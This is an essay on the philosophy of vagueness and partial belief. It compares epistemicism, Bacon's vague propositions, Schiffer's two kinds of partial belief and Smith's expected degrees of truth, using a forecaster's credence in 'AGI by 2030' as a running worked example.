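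Replacing credences with degrees of truth wouldn't help by itself. In Jan Łukasiewicz's version of fuzzy logic, the best known, if "if A then B" is completely true, then B is at least as true as A. So if "the Earth is a sphere" is true to degree 0.85 and the tautology is completely true, the absurd conclusion is again true to degree 0.85. Ngo doesn't endorse fuzzy logic as it stands. He mainly proposes judging whole models by how close they are to the truth, which makes a spherical model of the Earth better than a flat one.

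He is more convincing when he says that rewording a claim can change the standard by which people judge it. Most people will agree that the Earth is a sphere, but if someone mentions distances from the centre, they start to think about mountains. A forecaster who says "AGI" in one sentence and "matches people at all intellectual work" in the next may have changed her standard without noticing. She can use probability theory to detect that her credences are inconsistent, but she still has to find out which word changed meaning.

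### Bacon's vague propositions

Andrew Bacon's book *Vagueness and Thought* defends ordinary probability for vague claims in much more detail. According to Spencer's *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague* (2022), Bacon keeps classical logic, holds that every proposition is either true or false, and requires rational credences to obey the probability axioms. So he still accepts sharp boundaries, although he isn't a standard epistemicist. For example, MacFarlane's review, *Andrew Bacon, Vagueness and Thought*, points out that Bacon accepts that everyone's youth has a last nanosecond.

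Bacon starts from thought, whereas Williamson traces our ignorance of the boundary to the way people use words. Bacon argues that if nobody can know whether a two-thirds-full glass is pretty full, this should be so for speakers of every language, and even for creatures without language. On his view, people can believe vague propositions, and no vague proposition is identical to any precise one.

In the table of scores and lines, a complete precise description of the world would settle the row. Bacon holds that this description leaves several finer possibilities open, much like the cells in that row, which agree about everything precise and differ about what is vague. He assumes that the precise facts necessarily fix the vague ones, so only one of these possibilities could be true given those facts. But someone who knew every precise fact could still be unsure which, just as they could be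 unsure whether 17 is a small number.

Spencer describes two of his arguments for vague propositions. In one, you know that Harry has exactly 30,000 hairs, along with every other precise fact, and these facts make him a borderline case of baldness. It still seems rational to be unsure whether he is bald. A precise proposition would have a probability of 0 or 1 given all those facts, so the proposition you are unsure of must be vague.

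The other argument is that what we learn can be vague. Suppose you think Harry is equally likely to have one hair or 30,000, and a reliable informant tells you that he is bald. You should now think one hair is more likely, without ruling out 30,000. A precise proposition couldn't have this effect, because it would either rule out one of the numbers or leave them equally likely.

The forecaster's table gives the same kind of result. Suppose a reliable informant tells her only that AGI arrived by 2030. She can discard the three cells without AGI and double the other three, so that they add up to 1. Her credence that the best system scored 75 rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and her credence that it scored 95 rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so 75 goes from being two and a half times as likely as 95 to one and a half times as likely. Her credence that the line is at 70 also rises, from 0.6 to 0.84, so she has learned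 about the meaning of "AGI" as well as about the machines.

Bacon separates the vague from the precise with two principles about rational attitudes. One of them, Rational Supervenience, concerns priors, the credences a rational person would have before getting any evidence. *Vagueness and Uncertainty* (Bacon 2018) states it as the claim that any two rational priors that agree about all precise propositions agree about everything. MacFarlane's version is more explicit. For any complete precise description of the world, all rational people who have the concepts involved must give a vague proposition the same prior probability on the assumption that the description is true.

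Bacon reaches this principle through a more radical view, on which having a credence in a vague proposition is just having a certain pattern of credences in precise ones. He ends up rejecting that view because he thinks there is more to vague propositions, but he keeps its consequence that disagreements about vague propositions arise from disagreements about precise ones.

His other principle, Indifference, applies the same idea to preferences. If two outcomes agree about everything precise, it is irrational to prefer one to the other for its own sake. The forecaster may hope that the systems of 2030 can cure diseases, but once she knows exactly what they can do, she should no longer care whether they are AGI, even if she is still unsure. This would distinguish a borderline case from an ordinary unknown, such as what is inside a black hole, which a person can go on caring about.

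Indifference has awkward consequences, because most of what people care about is vague. MacFarlane gives health, friendship and happiness as examples, and reports that Bacon accepts that we shouldn't care about happiness for its own sake. Spencer is less troubled by examples like pain. If pain is vague, he thinks caring about how much something hurts is sensible, but also caring about whether it passes the threshold for "pain" is odd. He argues, however, that caring about truth for its own sake can be rational even if truth is vague.

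Rational Supervenience is even harder to accept. In an example from MacFarlane's review, Amy and Beth know every precise fact about Harry's head, but Amy's credence that he is bald is 0.82 and Beth's is 0.78. If they started with no other evidence, Bacon has to say that at least one of them is irrational or doesn't fully grasp the concept of baldness. The same applies to two forecasters who agree about every test score but have credences of 0.6 and 0.55 that a system with 75 points is AGI. People who agree on all the facts about AI systems still argue about whether to call them AGI, and it's difficult to believe that exactly one credence is correct.

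MacFarlane says the two principles are stipulated more than argued for, and he wonders how two people could share a concept if that requires such exact agreement. Replying that Amy and Beth have slightly different concepts of baldness would imply that the two forecasters also have different concepts of AGI, and so are not disagreeing about anything.

### What evidence could bear on the line

A forecaster who uses the formula needs credences about both the line and the scores. She can get evidence about the scores from past progress and tests, but it's much less clear where the 0.6 and 0.4 for the line should come from.

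A forecaster who is trying to work out what someone else meant by "AGI" can easily get some evidence by asking them or looking at which systems they have called AGI before. Linguists study this kind of inference for words such as "long". *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention* compared Bayesian accounts with people's judgments and reports that the accounts were better at modelling what people take a speaker to communicate than at modelling when people think a sentence is true. This limits their use to anyone who wants the probability that a claim is true.

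All this evidence may still leave the boundary unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. We could survey every speaker of English and examine every past use of "decapitate" without finding an answer, because nobody had such a man in mind. If the line for "AGI" is like this, no further observation will change the forecaster's credences about where it falls, and what remains of her uncertainty will depend entirely on her prior.

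Evidence usually reduces the effect of different starting points. If two people disagree about how often a coin lands heads, enough tosses will bring their estimates close together. But suppose one forecaster has a credence of 0.6 that the line for AGI is at 70, and another has a credence of 0.3. When the best system scores 75, their credences that it is AGI will be 0.6 and 0.3, and will stay there if they can learn nothing more from how people use the term. Bacon can say that one of them was irrational from the start, but they can't use his principle to work out which one, or what the correct number is.

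MacFarlane's *Vagueness as Indecision* gives a reason to think that people who are unsure whether a vague word applies aren't ignorant of anything. A new worker in an apple-sorting plant can see exactly how big each apple is. Her supervisor points to some and says "that's a large one", and she soon learns to sort them. She has learned how the supervisor uses "large", but nothing new about the apples' sizes. To agree with the supervisor, she must also adopt the same plan for using the word.

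Speakers can often choose where to draw the boundary of a vague word as they use it. Suppose there are eleven apples of different sizes. If I ask for "the large one", you will give me the biggest, and if I ask for "the four large ones", you will give me the biggest four. Both requests are legitimate, and before I spoke, nothing about the apples or the word "large" settled which boundary I would use.

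MacFarlane also argues that a hidden line couldn't help to explain how people communicate. He is responding to the linguist Christopher Kennedy, who holds that the context fixes an exact minimum size for "large", though we may not know whether it is 87, 88 or 89 millimetres. MacFarlane compares a speaker on this view to someone who points at a heap of coloured pills and says "this one is red", but can't say which pill she means. Kennedy could reply that we often understand a rule without knowing all its results, as when we understand "your mother" without knowing who she is. But a rule picks out the mother, and MacFarlane can't find one for "large". Even "significantly bigger than is typical" leaves open to whom the difference is significant and what kind of typical size the speaker has in mind.

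His argument is strongest for words like "large", whose boundary moves from one request to the next. "AGI" is less flexible, since no one could call a pocket calculator AGI and expect to be understood. But the comparison works well for borderline systems. If one company announces that a system with 75 points is AGI and another denies it, they may know the same facts about the system and be proposing different plans for using the word. Ngo suggests something similar when he describes vagueness as a question of which language to use and uncertainty as a question of what to believe within a language.

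If MacFarlane is right, the formula still gives a number that obeys the axioms, but the 0.6 in it doesn't measure ignorance about where a line falls. Robert Williams has a separate objection to averaging over lines. The forecaster can give the 0.6 an ordinary meaning by making it her credence that people in 2030, or a panel she names in advance, will call a system with 75 points AGI. Evidence about how people use the word then bears on it directly, and the panel's vote will show whether she was right. But this makes her 0.5 a forecast of what the panel will say, and someone who thinks the panel would be too generous could accept that forecast and still have a lower credence in "AGI by 2030".

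## Schiffer's two kinds of partial belief

Suppose a system is a borderline case of AGI, an accident is a borderline case of a catastrophe, and a forecaster believes each description to degree 0.5. If these partial beliefs come from uncertainty about where two unrelated boundaries lie, she should believe "this is AGI and that was a catastrophe" to degree 0.25. Stephen Schiffer thinks 0.25 is wrong because her partial beliefs don't come from uncertainty.

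In *The Things We Mean*, Schiffer (2003) distinguishes two kinds of partial belief. Standard partial belief (SPB) is ordinary credence, such as the attitude of someone who thinks it will probably rain tonight. A rational person's SPBs follow the axioms of probability. Vagueness-related partial belief (VPB) is a different attitude, such as that of someone who can see a man's scalp clearly but is only half inclined to call him bald. According to Schiffer, the probability axioms don't apply to VPB.

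One difference is that SPBs come with beliefs about what is likely. Someone who is fairly confident that her glasses are in her office also thinks they are likely to be there. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, imagines watching soldiers march past, each slightly shorter than the last, and gradually becoming less confident that the men in front of him are tall. It makes sense to say that they are less likely to be over 5 feet 10 inches, but it would be a mistake to say that they are less likely to be tall.

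Schiffer wants to use VPB to explain what indeterminacy is. Roughly, a claim is indeterminate if someone in ideal conditions for judging it could have a VPB in it. So it would be circular to define a VPB as a partial belief about something indeterminate. As MacFarlane explains in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, Schiffer instead distinguishes the two attitudes by the rules rational people follow in combining beliefs of each kind. Schiffer's account of VPB is therefore incomplete unless he can state its rules.

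### The argument from conjunction

MacFarlane illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose you are about to toss two fair coins, A and B. You believe to degree 0.5 that A will land heads and to degree 0.5 that B will land tails. The tosses are independent, so you should believe to degree 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that both will happen.

Now suppose that A is borderline shiny and B is borderline old. After inspecting them, you half-believe that A is shiny and half-believe that B is old. The same multiplication gives 0.25 for the claim that A is shiny and B is old, but it doesn't seem irrational to half-believe this claim too. You have seen both coins, and combining the two descriptions doesn't seem to add a second chance of being wrong.

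Wright discusses a similar example of Schiffer's, in which someone plucks out Tom Cruise's hairs one by one while he slowly gains weight. At some point he is a borderline case of both "bald" and "fat". If you can't weigh him or count his hairs, you might have a credence of 0.6 that he weighs more than 220 pounds and 0.6 that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. If these claims are independent, your credence that both are true should be 0.36, so you should reject the combined claim even though you lean towards each part. But if you are hesitantly inclined to call him fat and to call him bald, you can reasonably be just as inclined to call him both.

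The argument works only for words with unrelated boundaries, such as "shiny" and "old", so it doesn't apply to two systems judged by the same boundary for "AGI". It still works if your belief in the conjunction is weaker than your belief in each part, as long as it is stronger than multiplying the two would imply. Wright credits this observation to Elia Zardini in a later paper.

Wright thinks this is a serious new objection to epistemicism. If "fat" and "bald" have hidden boundaries, judging that Tom is fat and bald combines two risks of error, just as judging his weight and his number of hairs does. People should therefore be more reluctant to accept the combined claim than either claim alone, but apparently they aren't. The gap becomes very large with more claims. On the epistemicist's view, someone who half-believes each of ten unrelated borderline claims should have a credence of about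 0.001 that they are all true.

Epistemicists can reply that people who don't believe in hidden boundaries naturally don't worry about being on the wrong side of them. Wright's convert to epistemicism does multiply, as he should given his beliefs. So the fact that most people don't multiply doesn't by itself refute epistemicism. Schiffer also needs the claim that they are reasonable not to, which an epistemicist will deny. But for anyone who already doubts that hidden boundaries exist, the example of the coins makes it hard to see why one should multiply.

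### Four numbers for one claim

A person can have both attitudes to the same claim. Schiffer's "basic law" says that, for any claim p,

SPB(p) + SPB(not-p) + VPB(p) + VPB(not-p) = 1.

In the three-scenario example, the forecaster's SPBs are 0.2 in "AGI by 2030" and 0.3 in its negation. If she knew the borderline scenario was the actual one, she would have a VPB of 0.6 that the systems are AGI and 0.4 that they aren't. Schiffer's method weights these VPBs by her credence in the scenario, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for the claim and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for its negation.

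| | AGI by 2030 | No AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| SPB | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| VPB | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The four numbers add up to 1, as the law requires. If the borderline scenario comes true and she learns everything about the systems, her SPBs will both fall to 0 and her VPBs will rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

Adding the two numbers for "AGI by 2030" gives 0.5, the same answer as treating the boundary as an unknown. But another forecaster could also say "50%" and mean something very different. She might have an SPB of 0.5 in the claim, an SPB of 0.5 in its negation, and no VPB in either. She is sure that 2030 will bring either a clear case or a clear non-case, but doesn't know which.

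The first forecaster's SPBs add up to 0.5, not 1, so even SPBs violate some of the probability axioms when there are borderline cases. Field's credences can also add up to less than 1, but his account has no VPBs to make up the difference.

When someone is certain that claims are indeterminate, Schiffer proposes that their VPBs in those claims follow Łukasiewicz's rules from fuzzy logic. VPB(not-p) is 1 − VPB(p). The VPB in "p and q" is the smaller of the VPBs in p and q, and the VPB in "p or q" is the larger. With the borderline coins, these rules give 0.5 for "A is shiny and B is old", as Schiffer wants. Degree theorists often use the same rules for degrees of truth. Schiffer rejects degrees of truth and applies the rules to people's attitudes, but his proposal has many of the same problems.

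### Tek and Tim

MacFarlane adapts an example from Rosanna Keefe. Tek and Tim are both borderline cases of "tall", and you can see that Tek is taller. Your VPB that Tek is tall is 0.5 and your VPB that Tim is tall is 0.4. By the rule for negation, your VPB that Tek is not tall is also 0.5. The minimum rule then gives

VPB(Tim is tall and Tek is tall) = min(0.4, 0.5) = 0.4,

VPB(Tim is tall and Tek is not tall) = min(0.4, 0.5) = 0.4.

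So you should believe that both men are tall exactly as strongly as you believe that the shorter man is tall and the taller man isn't. But nobody who understands "tall" should be at all inclined to say the latter.

The rules go wrong because they use only the strength of each belief, not how the claims are related. "Tek is tall" and "Tek is not tall" both get 0.5, so swapping one for the other can't change the result. The rules therefore lose the penumbral connection between the two men's cases, which credences about a single shared line preserve.

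Schiffer's rules also give a VPB of 0.5 in "Tek is tall and Tek is not tall", which he is willing to accept. This is easier to defend, since people do say of borderline cases that "he is and he isn't". But MacFarlane finds a worse contradiction in Schiffer's treatment of conditionals. Suppose nobody tossed a particular coin. On Schiffer's view, "if someone tossed it, it landed heads" and "if someone tossed it, it landed tails" are both indeterminate. If you have a VPB of 0.5 in each, his rules give you a VPB of 0.5 in their conjunction. But you should be certain it's false that the coin, if tossed, landed both heads and tails.

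### Why the four numbers don't always add up

Most claims about the future could turn out to be clearly true, clearly false or borderline, so a person will have both SPBs and VPBs in them. Schiffer doesn't give general rules for combining these, only the basic law and three worked examples. For claims that are intuitively independent, MacFarlane extracts rules from one of the examples that amount to this:

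- SPB(p and q) = SPB(p) × SPB(q)
- SPB(not both) = SPB(not-p) + SPB(not-q) − SPB(not-p) × SPB(not-q)
- VPB(p and q) = the smaller of VPB(p) and VPB(q)
- VPB(not both) = the larger of VPB(not-p) and VPB(not-q)

In Schiffer's example, each claim and its negation have an SPB of 0.4 and a VPB of 0.1. The rules then give 0.16, 0.64, 0.1 and 0.1. MacFarlane shows that these add up to 1 only by coincidence.

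His counterexample uses Schiffer's own method for single claims. John is unsure how many hairs Frank has, with a credence of 0.3 in 37 hairs, 0.3 in 18, 0.2 in none and 0.2 in 5,000. If John were sure that Frank had 37 hairs, he would have a VPB of 0.5 that Frank is bald. If he were sure that Frank had 18, his VPB would be 0.8. He would be certain that Frank is bald if he were sure that Frank had no hairs, and certain that Frank isn't bald if he were sure that Frank had 5,000. So John's VPB that Frank is bald is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.39.

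John isn't sure of Mary's height either. He has a credence of 0.2 in 5 feet 8 inches and 0.2 in 5 feet 10, which would give him VPBs of 0.5 and 0.8 that she is tall. He also has a credence of 0.3 in 6 feet 4, which is clearly tall, and 0.3 in 4 feet 8, which clearly isn't. His VPB that Mary is tall is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.26. The other values follow in the same way:

| Claim | SPB | SPB in negation | VPB | VPB in negation | Total |
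|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank is bald | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Mary is tall | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Frank is bald and Mary is tall | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.97 |

The conjunction breaks the basic law, so the rules are inconsistent. The missing 0.03 comes from the VPBs. The conjunction is borderline if neither part is clearly false and at least one part is borderline. The chance that neither part is clearly false is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the chance that both are clearly true is 0.06, so the chance that the conjunction is borderline is 0.50. The two VPBs should therefore add up to 0.50, but under the minimum and maximum rules they add up to only 0.26 + 0.21 = 0.47.

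Schiffer accepted the counterexample and proposed a different rule, which MacFarlane discusses in *Reply to Schiffer*. The new rule sets the VPBs in "p and q" and "p or q" both to the mean of the VPBs in p and q when the two claims are fully indeterminate. Schiffer also applied it to Frank and Mary, although their cases aren't fully indeterminate. There it gives VPBs of 0.325 and 0.175, and the total is 1.

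The mean rule has strange consequences. If your VPBs in two unrelated claims are 0.8 and 0.2, your VPB in their conjunction should be 0.5, so you should believe that both are true much more strongly than you believe the second. For any fully indeterminate claim p, the rule gives a VPB of 0.5 in "p and not-p", even if your VPB in p is 0.9. The rule also doesn't resolve the Tek and Tim case, since it gives both combinations 0.45.

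The new rule doesn't restore consistency either. MacFarlane reduces John's credence that Frank has no hairs from 0.2 to 0.1, and raises his credence in 5,000 hairs to 0.3. The total for "Frank is bald and Mary is tall" is then 1.04. (MacFarlane miscalculates two of the VPBs, but the errors cancel out.) In another of his examples, two independent claims each have an SPB and a VPB of 0.3, and their negations each have an SPB and a VPB of 0.2. Both the old rules and the new one give a total of 0.95.

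One way to get a consistent total is to apply the minimum rule separately to each combination of hair count and height, then take the weighted average. Nicholas Smith's theory of degrees of truth uses this order. In the original Frank and Mary example, John would then have a VPB of 0.307 in the conjunction and 0.193 in its negation, which add up to the required 0.50.

But no formula that uses only the four numbers for each claim can always match this calculation. Suppose John would have a VPB of 0.65 in every borderline case, instead of 0.5 in some and 0.8 in others. His four numbers for "Frank is bald" and for "Mary is tall" would be unchanged, but his VPB in the conjunction would be 0.325 instead of 0.307. The repair also can't help with Tek and Tim, because you already know both men's heights, so there is only one combination to consider.

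### Does VPB explain vagueness?

Field (2016), in *Vagueness, partial belief, and logic*, discusses Schiffer's novel claims that vagueness is a psychological phenomenon and that it's indeterminate whether classical logic applies where vagueness matters.

Wright objects to the psychological claim because a neurological disorder could presumably give someone a VPB that it will snow tomorrow without making "it will snow tomorrow" vague. Schiffer therefore requires that the VPB come from the person's concept. When a man is borderline bald, for example, the person's concept of baldness must rule out any SPB that he is bald or that he isn't, and must lead the person to have a VPB that he is.

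Wright replies with a dilemma. If her concept of baldness produces the VPB, the vagueness must already be in the concept, and the VPB is only an effect of it. If her concept doesn't produce the VPB, VPBs could in principle occur with any claim, and having one can't be what makes a claim vague. Wright thinks the dilemma needs a clear answer, but he doesn't think it rules out every psychological account of vagueness.

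Wright also argues that VPBs can arise from an incomplete definition, without any vagueness. Schiffer's invented word "schmadult" applies to everyone past a certain birthday in their early twenties and to nobody under 17, with no rule for the ages between. Wright adds "schmall", which applies to people under 5 feet 6 inches and not to people over 6 feet. Suppose a 19-year-old is 5 feet 10. Anyone who partially believes that he is a schmadult and partially believes that he is schmall will presumably be no less confident that he is both. So degrees of belief also fail to multiply when a definition leaves a gap, although this failure was supposed to be distinctive of VPB.

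According to Nubiola's review of *Stephen Schiffer's theory of vagueness*, Paul Horwich finds Schiffer's approach coherent but thinks that giving up or suspending classical logic, and the probability calculus with it, is ad hoc, awkward and unnecessary. Schiffer replied that Horwich had not made it credible that our use of "bald" could make the word mean having fewer than, say, 3,832 hairs. That is a fair complaint about hidden boundaries, but it doesn't supply the missing rules for VPBs.

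### Two attitudes without a calculus

Wright's objections count against using VPB to define vagueness, and MacFarlane's count against the rules for calculating with it. Neither shows that there is only one kind of partial belief. MacFarlane calls the idea of two dimensions "intuitively compelling and potentially very fruitful", and Wright thinks the phenomenon is hard to dismiss, though he wants to know what varies in degree and how to measure it. He thinks betting, the usual way to measure credences, doesn't work for VPBs because a borderline case has no outcome to bet on.

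*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* (2025) gives a practical reason not to merge the two. It argues that two rational people with the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief can make different decisions because their degrees of belief are of different kinds. This might happen with the two forecasters who say "50%". Suppose both want a clear answer about whether the systems of 2030 are AGI, and each can pay for thorough tests. The forecaster who expects a clear case either way has good reason to pay. The other sees an even chance that the tests will leave her as ambivalent as before, so she should pay less.

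This example shows that a single figure leaves out something that matters to the forecasters' decisions. It doesn't prove that there are two attitudes, since the forecasters' ordinary credences in the three scenarios could explain the difference.

Looking for better rules may be a mistake. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, doubts that any systematic theory of degrees can describe belief in borderline cases. If Keefe is right, the forecaster can report her slight leaning towards calling the borderline systems AGI alongside her three credences, but she shouldn't expect a formula to turn that leaning into a number for "there will be AGI by 2030 and a catastrophe will follow".

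## Degree of belief as expected degree of truth

Nicholas Smith thinks people have only one kind of partial belief, which reflects both what they don't know and how vague the claim is. On his view, a person's credence in a claim is the claim's average degree of truth across possibilities, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is.

In *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, Smith (2008) argues that an accurate theory of vagueness must allow degrees of truth. He thinks that if two men have almost the same amount of hair, "he is bald" must be almost equally true of both. This couldn't always hold if every such sentence were simply true or false.

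Keefe illustrates the rule with a man called Don, whom you have never seen. You think he is equally likely to have either of two heights, and you know that both are borderline tall. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "Don is tall" would be true to degree 0.4 at the first height and 0.7 at the second. Your credence that Don is tall should be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. If you thought the first height had a probability of 0.8, your credence would fall to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46. In general,

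credence in A = Σ P(w) × T(A, w),

where w stands for a possibility, P(w) is the person's credence in it, and T(A, w) is how true A would be if it were actual.

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, had published this formula in 1968 as a definition of the probability of a fuzzy event. He let outcomes belong to an event to a degree, rather than only in full or not at all, then multiplied each outcome's probability by that degree and added the results. *An Introduction to Fuzzy & Annotated Semantic Web Languages* (2018) calls this average "expected truth" and uses tomorrow's rain as an example. Nobody knows how many millimetres will fall per hour, and some rates are borderline cases of "heavy rain".

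In the three-scenario example, with the 0.6 read as a degree of truth, the forecaster's credence in "AGI by 2030" is

0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.5.

By the usual rule for negation, "no AGI by 2030" is true to degree 0 in the first scenario, 0.4 in the second and 1 in the third. Her credence in it is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5. The two credences add up to 1, as in ordinary probability theory.

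### Where the rule breaks the probability axioms

For degrees of truth, Smith uses the same minimum rule for "and" and maximum rule for "or" that Schiffer first proposed for VPBs. The forecaster applies them within each scenario before taking the average:

| Scenario | Credence | AGI | Not AGI | AGI and not AGI | AGI or not AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly AGI | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Borderline | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
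| Clearly not AGI | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected degree of truth | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The probability axioms require "AGI and not AGI" to have a probability of 0 and "AGI or not AGI" to have a probability of 1. Smith's rule gives 0.2 and 0.8. The difference comes entirely from the borderline scenario, which adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the first value and subtracts the same amount from the second.

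If the forecaster were certain that 2030 would bring a clear case or a clear non-case, every degree of truth in the table would be 0 or 1. The average would then be the total weight of the scenarios where the claim is true, which is its ordinary probability. Smith calls this a vagueness-free situation. In an uncertainty-free situation, only one possibility is left, and the forecaster's credence equals the claim's degree of truth in it.

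Most forecasts fall between these extremes, and the forecaster's credence in a borderline outcome limits how far they can depart from the axioms. The contradiction "AGI and not AGI" is at most half true, which happens when "AGI" is exactly half true. So if a forecaster has a credence of 0.5 in a borderline outcome, her credence in "AGI and not AGI" can be at most 0.25, and her credence in "AGI or not AGI" must be at least 0.75. If her credence in a borderline outcome is only 0.02, the limits are 0.01 and 0.99.

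Even a small credence in a contradiction is a problem for Smith, because he wants to keep classical logic. Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of the book, explains that Smith tries to keep it by defining a valid inference as one whose conclusion is true to degree at least 0.5 whenever its premises are true to a degree above 0.5. "A or not-A" is always true to degree 0.5 or more, so it counts as a logical truth. "A and not-A" is never true to a degree above 0.5, so it counts as a contradiction, from which anything follows. In ordinary logical languages, this definition allows the same inferences as classical logic.

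But people normally use logic to work out what to believe. They should be certain of logical truths and completely reject contradictions. If the forecaster knew that "this is AGI" was exactly half true, then under Smith's rule for credence she would half-believe both "this is AGI or it isn't" and "this is AGI and it isn't", though his logic counts the first as a logical truth and the second as a contradiction. Williams concludes that Smith can avoid inconsistency only by giving up the idea that his logic guides belief.

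There is another logic that fits the rule better. In this logic, B follows from A only if B can never be less true than A. Expected degrees of truth then obey three conditions much like the probability axioms:

- A logical truth has credence 1 and a contradiction has credence 0.
- If B follows from A, one's credence in B is at least as high as one's credence in A.
- The credences in "A and B" and "A or B" add up to the same total as the credences in A and B.

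The forecaster satisfies the last condition, since 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.5 + 0.5. She also satisfies the first, but only because "AGI or not AGI" is no longer a logical truth. So a degree theorist who wants logic to guide belief has to give up the law of excluded middle, which Smith had hoped to keep.

Some of the results are hard to accept under either logic. Keefe considers a patch of colour on the border between red and orange. People are strongly inclined to agree that it is red or orange, but for Smith this claim can't be truer than the truer of the two descriptions, which may be only about half true. Williams finds it implausible that some explicit contradictions deserve an intermediate credence.

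### Smith's argument from action

Smith's main argument for a single kind of credence is about action. Like the philosopher Frank Ramsey, he thinks a degree of belief is the strength of a person's tendency to act as if a claim were true. Suppose you are unsure what a dog called Fido will do, and some of the things he might do would make him only a borderline case of a dangerous dog. Smith points out that you can't tend both strongly and weakly to act as if Fido is dangerous. When he barks, you can back away slowly or run away screaming, but not both at once. Your uncertainty about what he will do and the vagueness of "dangerous" must therefore combine into a tendency with one strength. Smith also worries that if people had two degrees of belief in the same claim, it might be impossible to know even roughly what those degrees were.

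A person could have separate attitudes to vagueness and to ignorance that together produce a single action, but combine differently depending on what is at stake. So the fact that you will do only one thing when Fido barks doesn't show that one number determines what you do in every situation.

Alexandra Zinke uses this gap in her reply to Smith, *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision*. She describes two rational people who have the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief but decide differently.

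An invented case shows how this can happen. Ann and Ben both like coffee, and they dislike tea and coffee-tea mixtures equally. Their enjoyment scores would be 10 for coffee, 4 for water, and 0 for tea or a mixture. Each can have either water or whatever is in a covered cup.

Ann knows that her cup contains pure coffee or pure tea, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Ben knows that his cup contains a mixture of the two, and that "this is coffee" is exactly half true of it. By Smith's rule, both have a credence of 0.5 in "this is coffee". Ann should take the cup, because its expected value to her is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is more than the 4 she would get from the water. Ben should take the water, because he is certain to get no enjoyment from the cup.

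Smith could answer that Ann and Ben really want something that is *definitely* coffee. Ann's credence that her cup is definitely coffee is 0.5 and Ben's is 0, which explains why they choose differently. This is a fair description of the case, but it means that they are acting on an ordinary credence in a claim that is clearly true or clearly false in each of their possibilities. Their credence of 0.5 in "this is coffee" then plays no part in explaining their choices.

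Keefe discusses a similar case from Dorothy Edgington, in which someone who wants coffee has no tendency to reach for a drink on the border between coffee and tea. Keefe accepts that the person's behavior in that case might match how true it is that the drink is definitely coffee. But someone could reasonably get some satisfaction from mixtures that are nearly coffee and much less from those in the middle. That person's tendency to reach for a cup would then match neither how true it is that the cup contains coffee nor how true it is that it definitely does.

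Smith's number gives the right expected value only when each scenario is worth an amount proportional to how true the claim is in it. Suppose a company will earn $10 million by 2030 if there is clearly AGI, $6 million in the borderline scenario and nothing otherwise. Its expected earnings are 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = $5 million, and multiplying $10 million by the forecaster's credence of 0.5 gives the same answer. But if the company would earn only $1 million in the borderline scenario, its expected earnings are $2.5 million, and multiplying by the credence would still give $5 million, twice the correct figure.

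Even in the cases that suit Smith, degrees of belief in the vague claim may not explain what people do. His example is choosing a tall player for a basketball team, where the taller a player is, the better. Keefe replies that you would choose one borderline tall player over another simply because you believed he was taller, without needing any degree of belief in "he is tall".

Williams raises a different doubt, about Smith's assumption that the ideal attitude to a claim that is 60% true is a credence of 0.6. One could hold the same theory of truth and say that the ideal attitude is to be conflicted, disposed to judge 60% of the time that a system is AGI and 40% of the time that it isn't. The semantics would be identical, but vague claims would have a very different role in our lives. So Smith's account of credence needs support beyond the theory that truth comes in degrees.

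### Two people who know all the facts

Keefe's central objection is that Smith's formula does not allow people to differ about borderline cases. Bob and Cam can both see Tek and know exactly how tall he is. If both had to draw a boundary for "tall", Bob would put it lower than Cam would, and he is a little more inclined than she is to call Tek tall. It seems natural to say that Bob has a higher degree of belief than Cam that Tek is tall.

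But Bob and Cam each have only one possibility left, so the formula sets both their credences equal to the actual degree of truth of "Tek is tall". The probabilities in the formula describe the person's state of mind, but the degrees of truth are supposed to be objective. When no one is uncertain, the probabilities make no difference, so everyone must have the same credence.

A referee for Keefe's paper pointed out that ordinary credences also depend on objective facts, since a claim is either true or false in each possibility whatever anyone thinks of it. Keefe answers that people can still weight those possibilities differently, and that when no vagueness is involved, these different weights are enough to explain their disagreements. I think this is right. Two people who know every relevant fact about whether it rained will agree about whether it rained, so requiring them to have the same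 credence does no harm. Bob and Cam, however, disagree even though they know all the relevant facts.

Smith could treat the formula as an ideal that Bob and Cam may fail to meet. On this reading, the forecaster should aim for a credence of 0.6 in the borderline scenario because the claim would be true to degree 0.6, even if she isn't sure of that figure. If she thinks the right degree is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, she can average the two and get 0.6. But she would be unsure of the exact degree even if she knew everything about the systems and how people use the word "AGI". This hidden degree of truth is very similar to the hidden boundary that makes epistemicism hard to believe.

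Keefe also doubts that anyone could measure such credences. The usual method is to look at bets, but Smith rules this out because he thinks it is irrational to bet on a claim that may turn out borderline. He later considers bets with partial payouts. Ruling out ordinary bets creates a further problem for a single overall credence. A person with a credence of 0.5 should be willing to bet at suitable odds if the 0.5 comes only from ignorance, but shouldn't bet at all if it comes from vagueness. She therefore needs to know where the 0.5 came from to decide whether to bet.

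One could instead ask people to choose between objects. To compare someone's belief that a ball is red with her belief that a rabbit is big, one would have to ask something like whether she would take this reddish ball or this biggish rabbit if she wanted a red ball and a big rabbit equally. Keefe thinks people might just answer arbitrarily. She concludes that we have little reason to think our attitudes to borderline cases have the fine numerical structure that Smith's theory needs.

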